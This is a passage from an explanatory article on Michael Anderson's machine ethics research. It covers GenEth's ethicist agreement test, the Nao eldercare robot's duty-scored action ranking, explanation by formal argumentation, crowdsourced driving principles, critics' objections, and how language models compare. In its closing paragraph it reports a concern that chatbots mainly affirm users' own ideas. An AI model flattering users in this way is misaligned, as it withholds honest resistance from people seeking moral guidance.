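A bigger problem is that 17 of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth builds its principles to fit the training cases, so these questions can only show whether other ethicists share the judgements used in training. Only the other 11 test the principles on new cases, and the paper's text doesn't give a separate agreement rate for them. From the totals alone, that rate could be as low as 69%, if all 17 disagreements were on new questions, or as high as 100%, if none were.

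A majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on every question, so no other set of answers could have scored higher than 123. The score fell short of 140 because the ethicists disagreed with one another. The Andersons took these results as evidence of a consensus.

That goes too far. All 17 disagreements came from the four outside ethicists and were spread over 11 questions, with never more than two on the same question. Two outsiders must therefore have disagreed on six of the questions, so the outsiders were split two against two and the project's ethicist supplied the majority. The Andersons held that machines shouldn't act without a consensus, and by that standard six splits in 28 questions are more worrying than the 12% of answers that didn't match. Treatment refusals were the most contested domain, though the Andersons thought a robot was less likely to work there anyway.

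Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object to all tests of this kind because the tests cover a machine's answers but not its reasoning. Winfield and colleagues strongly agree, and would prefer designers to verify how a machine decides. The objection applies less to GenEth than to most systems, since anyone can read its principle and find the fault in the first driving clause. The test would catch that fault only if it included a question about it.

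### How a robot picks its next action

A principle that compares two actions can also rank a whole list of them. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, called this "case-supported principle-based behavior". The robot scores all its possible actions, sorts them by the principle and carries out the top one. If several tie for first, it may choose any of them. Ranking can lead a robot to help someone, while an ethical governor like Arkin's can only restrain it.

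Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, worked with the couple to get this running on Nao. The robot repeats the whole decision about ten times a second, so it can drop one task when a more pressing one comes up.

Their eldercare robot has ten true-or-false perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility". It has six actions: charge, remind, engage the patient, warn the patient, notify the overseer and look for a task. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, uses the perceptions to score each action on seven duties. In an example from the 2017 talk *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz), reminding is the only action that honours a commitment. It scores 1 on that duty and the other five actions score −1, so the robot gives the reminder.

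The decision tree comes from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. Ten true-or-false perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, though many could never occur, and the tree has to cover any that the examples leave out. If it gives an action the wrong scores, even a good principle will rank that action wrongly.

The published eldercare principle doesn't guarantee a transitive relation between actions, though Anderson and Anderson wrote that a principle can define one. In a transitive relation, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. One of the principle's ten clauses counts an action as at least as good as another even if it scores 1 lower on staying ready for work, provided it does no worse on anything else. If three actions differ only in readiness, with scores of −1, 0 and 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with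 the third, but the third beats the first. A sorting routine that compares only neighbours could therefore leave the worst of the three at the top.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, reported running the system on a simulated robot and a real one. The paper appeared in a 2019 special issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE*, and Winfield and colleagues introduced the issue with their survey. They described all five ethical robots, including the Andersons', as proofs of concept in constrained laboratory settings, and knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use. The Andersons' 2010 and 2015 papers describe a prototype and report no trial with patients, and their principle for driving never controlled a car.

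Caring for real patients would test the robot's perceptions far more than its principle. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot must recognise when a person is at risk. They also note that having a nurse in the room changes the situation, but none of the robot's ten perceptions registers whether one is there.

### Explaining the robot's choice

*Robot Be Good* opens with a robot giving the television remote to one resident and explaining to another that this is fair because she watched her favourite show the day before. Eight years later, *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) reported that the existing version of the eldercare robot still "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken". The knowledge needed for an explanation was scattered across the decision tree, the scores and the clauses.

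Beishui Liao, a logician at Zhejiang University in China, brought in formal argumentation, a method for working out which claims to accept when some count against others. The couple's project site, Machine Ethics, also lists Leon van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg. He had worked with Liao on moral agreements between the parties a machine affects, but he didn't co-write the explanation paper.

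Their main example is a patient who has had a reminder and refused the medicine, while the robot's battery is full. The decision tree gives these scores, leaving out two duties on which every action scores 0:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
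| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The table lists the actions in the order the principle ranks them. Warning the patient that the robot will contact the overseer comes first because it prevents as much harm as notifying the overseer straight away and intrudes less on the patient's autonomy.

To explain this, the method makes an argument for each action that satisfies at least one duty, which excludes engaging and reminding. If a clause ranks one action above another, the argument for the higher action attacks the argument for the lower one. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it stands. The argument for charging fails because of a clause that ranks an action higher if it scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm, within limits on three other duties. The resulting explanation is that preventing harm to the patient,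 even with some loss of autonomy, outweighs keeping the robot ready. It leaves out doing good because both actions score −1 on that duty.

Liao and colleagues also applied the method to the robot's perceptions. If the sensors reported that the battery was both low and fully charged, the original system could not detect the conflict. In the new one, a further perception that the battery is abnormal defeats the claim that it is full, so the robot concludes that it is low. Charging then scores 2 for readiness instead of 1, but warning still comes first. That is the right priority as long as the battery lasts until the robot reaches the patient, but the scores don't take into account whether it will.

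The paper proves that the arguments always pick out the same actions as the original ranking, so the explanation always matches the decision. It doesn't test whether patients or nurses find such explanations useful. It also doesn't trace a clause back to the cases that produced it, which the authors left for later work. A doctor who disagreed with the robot would probably want to see those cases first.

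## His views on AI, his later collaborations and his critics

Anderson wrote most of his papers with other people, so they rarely show his individual views. The 2021 interview (Anderson and colleagues) is more useful because it prints his answers separately from Susan Leigh Anderson's. Byford's 2017 podcast covers some of the same topics. Its summary lists "AI as the continuation of humanity into space" but doesn't attribute the idea to either Anderson.

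### What he thinks about AI

Anderson makes fairly modest claims about machine ethics. Interviewers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos asked whether computing ethics put him in the tradition of Hobbes and Leibniz, who treated thought itself as calculation. He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to get there from making machines behave ethically towards people. He said that most of the many difficulties philosophers had found in ethics over the centuries would probably affect machine ethics too, but he hoped that working in a constrained domain might shed new light on some of them. Susan Leigh Anderson said that ethics is computable in principle, but doubted that artistic ideas are.

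The interviewers also asked whether a machine could get stuck between two conflicting duties. Anderson replied that if the duties are that closely matched, the machine can pick either one when time runs out. He quoted a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once made to Susan: "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This works when the duties really are tied, but GenEth's driving principle also produced a tie between hitting a child and missing one, where choosing arbitrarily would be terrible.

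In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Anderson called the laws a landmark, but criticised them as underspecified, incomplete, too rigidly ranked and dependent on "slave-like obedience". He thought whether a robot should look after itself first depends on the situation. A care robot with a low battery should recharge if nothing else is pressing, but not if its user could come to great harm in the meantime. He thought a robot has a duty to maintain itself so that it can carry out its other duties, but denied that this duty implies any moral status for the robot.

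He was cautious about superintelligence and said the couple had deliberately kept to immediate, practical problems. He didn't predict whether it would ever arrive, but warned that if it did before people had thought much about how it should treat them, they would probably have little say in the matter.

His greatest hope for AI is much less practical. Intelligence exists only in human bodies, "a vessel so fragile" that he thought it might be wise to develop a backup. If humans are the only intelligent creatures in the universe, he said, letting intelligence die out through inaction would be the ultimate tragedy. This is more a hope than an argument, and it leaves open what would have to survive, since a machine could keep the ability to prove theorems but lose everything its makers cared about.

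### Who decides what a machine should do

Anderson was firm that there is "expertise in ethics as there is in any academic discipline". He said people overlook it because they make ethical decisions every day. He thought most people's intuitive decisions are partial, inconsistent and based on too few of the relevant factors.

But experts disagree, and ethics has no obvious way to settle their disputes. Schuster and Kilov (2025) point out in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that a biopsy can show which of two dermatologists is right about a mole, but ethicists have no comparable test. They add that MedEthEx can't learn from trainers who disagree, because it needs one definite answer for each training case.

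For many years the couple held that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. The Andersons expected this to leave plenty for machines to do, because they thought people were more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That is believable for a robot that brings medicine, but less so for a car that has to choose whom to hit.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael had held that machines shouldn't act autonomously where life-and-death decisions come up. By her own account, she changed her mind about driverless cars after discussions with Edmond Awad, a researcher at the University of Exeter. She argued that everyone agrees we should cause the least harm, and that driverless cars would kill fewer people than distracted, tired or impaired drivers do. The public resists them, partly because one killed someone in Arizona. Giving people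 a say in what the cars should do in deadly situations might be enough to win them over.

She thought this was consistent with the couple's old position, because humans would still decide the rules that the cars follow. But humans also write the rules for an autonomous weapon, so on this reading the old position would rule out very little. The interview gives only her account of the change, though Michael co-wrote the paper that developed the idea.

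### Putting public opinion into a principle

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) proposed using the public as a tie-breaker when experts can't agree. Experts choose the features that matter, and members of the public judge short dilemmas involving them. Inductive logic programming then turns the majority's verdicts into a principle that machines can follow and policymakers can read.

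The example uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers took sixteen dilemmas that varied the number of people, their sex and whether they were crossing the road legally. About 1,200 people had given some 15,500 answers to them. In one dilemma, the car can continue and kill two men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill one woman who is crossing illegally. The majority chose to swerve:

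| | People | Females | Adults | Law-abiding | Males | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve (majority's choice) | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Differentials** | **1** | **−2** | **1** | **3** | **4** | **0** |

In all sixteen dilemmas, the majority saved whoever was crossing legally, and in eight of them this meant one more death. The researchers summed up the policy as "spare the legal over the illegal".

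The program learned a messier principle, under which one action is preferable to another if it is no more than 2 worse on sparing the law-abiding, no more than 1 worse on sparing the young, and either no more than 3 worse on sparing females or at least 2 better on sparing males. The condition about the law-abiding would have been enough, because the majority's choice is always 3 better on that duty.

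The extra conditions make no difference to the sixteen dilemmas, but they affect new ones. Suppose the car must kill either one girl or two men, all of them crossing illegally. Saving the men scores 2 worse on sparing the young, so under the principle the car should save the girl. Many people would agree, but these voters never made that choice, because none of the sixteen dilemmas set a child against an adult. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, whose guidelines the paper discusses, strictly prohibited distinctions based on age.

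Awad and colleagues also describe a second algorithm, meant to produce a clearer rule for policymakers. For each duty, it sets the bound at the lowest differential among the preferred actions. The worked example in the preprint mistakenly uses verdicts from an invented policy instead of the public's. The resulting rule allows an action to be 3 worse on sparing the law-abiding, so in the dilemma above each option counts as preferable to the other. With the public's verdicts, the same algorithm requires an action to be at least 3 better on that duty, which expresses "spare the legal" numerically.

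The voters were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and the authors recommend using a nationally representative sample in practice. They also admit that the experts' choice of features can be biased and can greatly affect the outcome.

A better sample wouldn't fully answer Schuster and Kilov. They say people might have good reason to accept a decision they disagree with if whoever made it probably knows better, as a surgeon does, or if a fair procedure produced it, as in an election. They argue that crowdsourcing meets neither condition when the question is morally controversial. The tie-breaker proposal is stronger than plain crowdsourcing because experts supervise it and the public votes only where the experts are divided. But it still depends on the vote being a fair procedure, and people who lose a vote on a website have much less reason to accept the result than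 people who lose an election.

### *Computational ethics*

Awad's next paper with the couple, *Computational ethics* (2022), was far more ambitious. It set out a research programme joining machine ethics to the study of how people make moral decisions. Anderson is third of its twenty authors, after Awad and Sydney Levine, who contributed equally. It is hard to say how much of the paper is his, but parts resemble his earlier work.

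The authors take David Marr's research on vision as their model. Marr explained vision precisely enough that it could be programmed, which helped both engineers building computer vision systems and scientists studying the brain. The authors want to do the same for ethics through reflective equilibrium, the method behind MedEthEx. Researchers would write moral principles in logic or code and check them against intuitions measured in representative samples of experts and the public.

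One of their examples is an algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients and gives priority to those in better general health. A test shows that this seemingly reasonable rule disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. The researchers then have to state a concern about fairness that they had left out, and change the principle. GenEth would probably have missed this problem because it looks for contradictions between individual cases, and the unfairness only becomes visible across many of them.

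### Objections to machine ethics

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins have called for "a moratorium on the commercialization of robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". *Computational ethics* quotes them and replies that a shortage of caregivers will bring more robots into hospitals and nursing homes, where they will face moral trade-offs. It concedes that inevitability alone wouldn't justify moral machines, but argues that if moral reasoning helps robots do less harm and better protect patients' autonomy, that is a reason to build it in.

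A critic could answer that designers should settle the trade-offs in advance and give the robot a list of instructions. In their GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson argued that such a list would be difficult or impossible to write for a large set of actions, and that the robot therefore needs a general rule. But their eldercare robot has so few actions and perceptions that a computer could easily store one. Their argument is much stronger for a robot with a more varied job.

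Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued for safety engineering in a 2013 paper subtitled "Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach". Anderson also wants a guarantee of how a machine will behave, so his view is closer to Yampolskiy's than the subtitle suggests. But a robot that can't injure anyone still has to decide whether to remind a patient again or leave them in peace. Susan Leigh Anderson said that there are always better and worse actions, so the learned principle should govern everything the machine does, however trivial. The GenEth paper gives the example of a machine staying awake when it could sleep, which uses more energy and shortens its life. A care robot probably needs both hard limits, in case its principle is faulty, and the principle itself, to choose among the actions those limits allow.

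Gounaris and Kosteletos argued that a machine with a finite list of principles and features may fail to recognise that something outside the list matters. Susan Leigh Anderson replied that machines will work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, and that each domain has a limited number of relevant features. Michael Anderson said that the problem also applies to people, and that anything with finite capabilities will make mistakes and, with luck, learn from them. He also doubted that the number of ethically relevant features is infinite, pointing out that utilitarians might recognise only one, net good.

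The comparison with people is only partly fair. A nurse in an unfamiliar situation can sense that something is wrong and ask a colleague, even if she can't say what it is. The Andersons' robot can't take account of a missing feature until an ethicist adds it, perhaps after the robot has acted badly. A finite list also doesn't help much if it is too long for anyone to finish. *Computational ethics* acknowledges the related danger that researchers may ignore or abandon ethical concepts that are hard to formalise.

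### Language models and the shortage of ethical data

In 2021 Anderson doubted that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would be of much use in ethics. He thought this "silver bullet" needed a lot of data and that ethics had too little. He also objected that such systems learn from unvetted data in a way nobody can inspect. He couldn't see how anyone would ever guarantee that they behave ethically, and he thought they were unlikely to be acceptable without that guarantee. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on language models since 2022, the year of the newest project on the couple's site, Machine Ethics.

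The complaint about the amount of data has not held up. Ethicists have carefully labelled only a small number of cases, but language models also learn from ordinary writing, which is full of people praising, blaming and giving advice. Schuster and Kilov describe an early example, Delphi, which answers prompts such as "lying to a friend" with a moral verdict. Its developers took a model trained on a vast amount of internet text and trained it further on crowdworkers' moral judgements. Delphi gave more plausible and consistent verdicts than other systems of its generation.

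Later models did better still. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, compared models from eight developers and found that their ethical judgements broadly converged, typically emphasising fairness and the reduction of harm. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, cites research finding that people perceive chatbots as more trustworthy than human ethics experts.

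Ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, which is weaker evidence than a finding that it is right. But Anderson's own Ethical Turing Test also measured agreement, and by that kind of standard deep learning has produced good moral judgement.

Anderson's argument about guarantees was stronger. He told his interviewers that consistent, impartial treatment of like cases was what machine ethics had to offer. MedEthEx always gives the same advice for the same scores. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) notes that a language model, by contrast, can give different judgements, with different reasons, when someone poses the same dilemma twice.

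However, his guarantee covers only the step from scores to action, not whether the scores or the principle are sound. For example, the principle learned from the Moral Machine always applies its preference for the young, even though the voters never chose between a child and an adult.

Some developers also use a written list of principles to train their language models, as in constitutional AI. This resembles the Andersons' approach, but their eldercare robot applies its principle every time it chooses an action, while a list used in training influences the finished model without guaranteeing that it will comply in a given conversation. If the robot ranks two actions wrongly, an engineer can find the clause responsible and change it, but a developer who rewrites a sentence in a constitution has to train the model again and check whether its behaviour has changed. Schuster and Kilov also argue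 that constitutional AI has the same problem with disagreement as crowdsourcing, since people who reasonably reject the model's controversial judgements still have no good reason to accept them.

Anderson's prediction about acceptance was wrong, at least for advice. Richter reports that people often ask chatbots for moral guidance, although developers didn't design them for it. He worries that chatbots mainly affirm the user's own ideas, when good moral judgement needs some resistance, as a friend or teacher might provide. A chatbot that agrees with every user would also lack the impartiality that Anderson hoped machines could bring to ethics.
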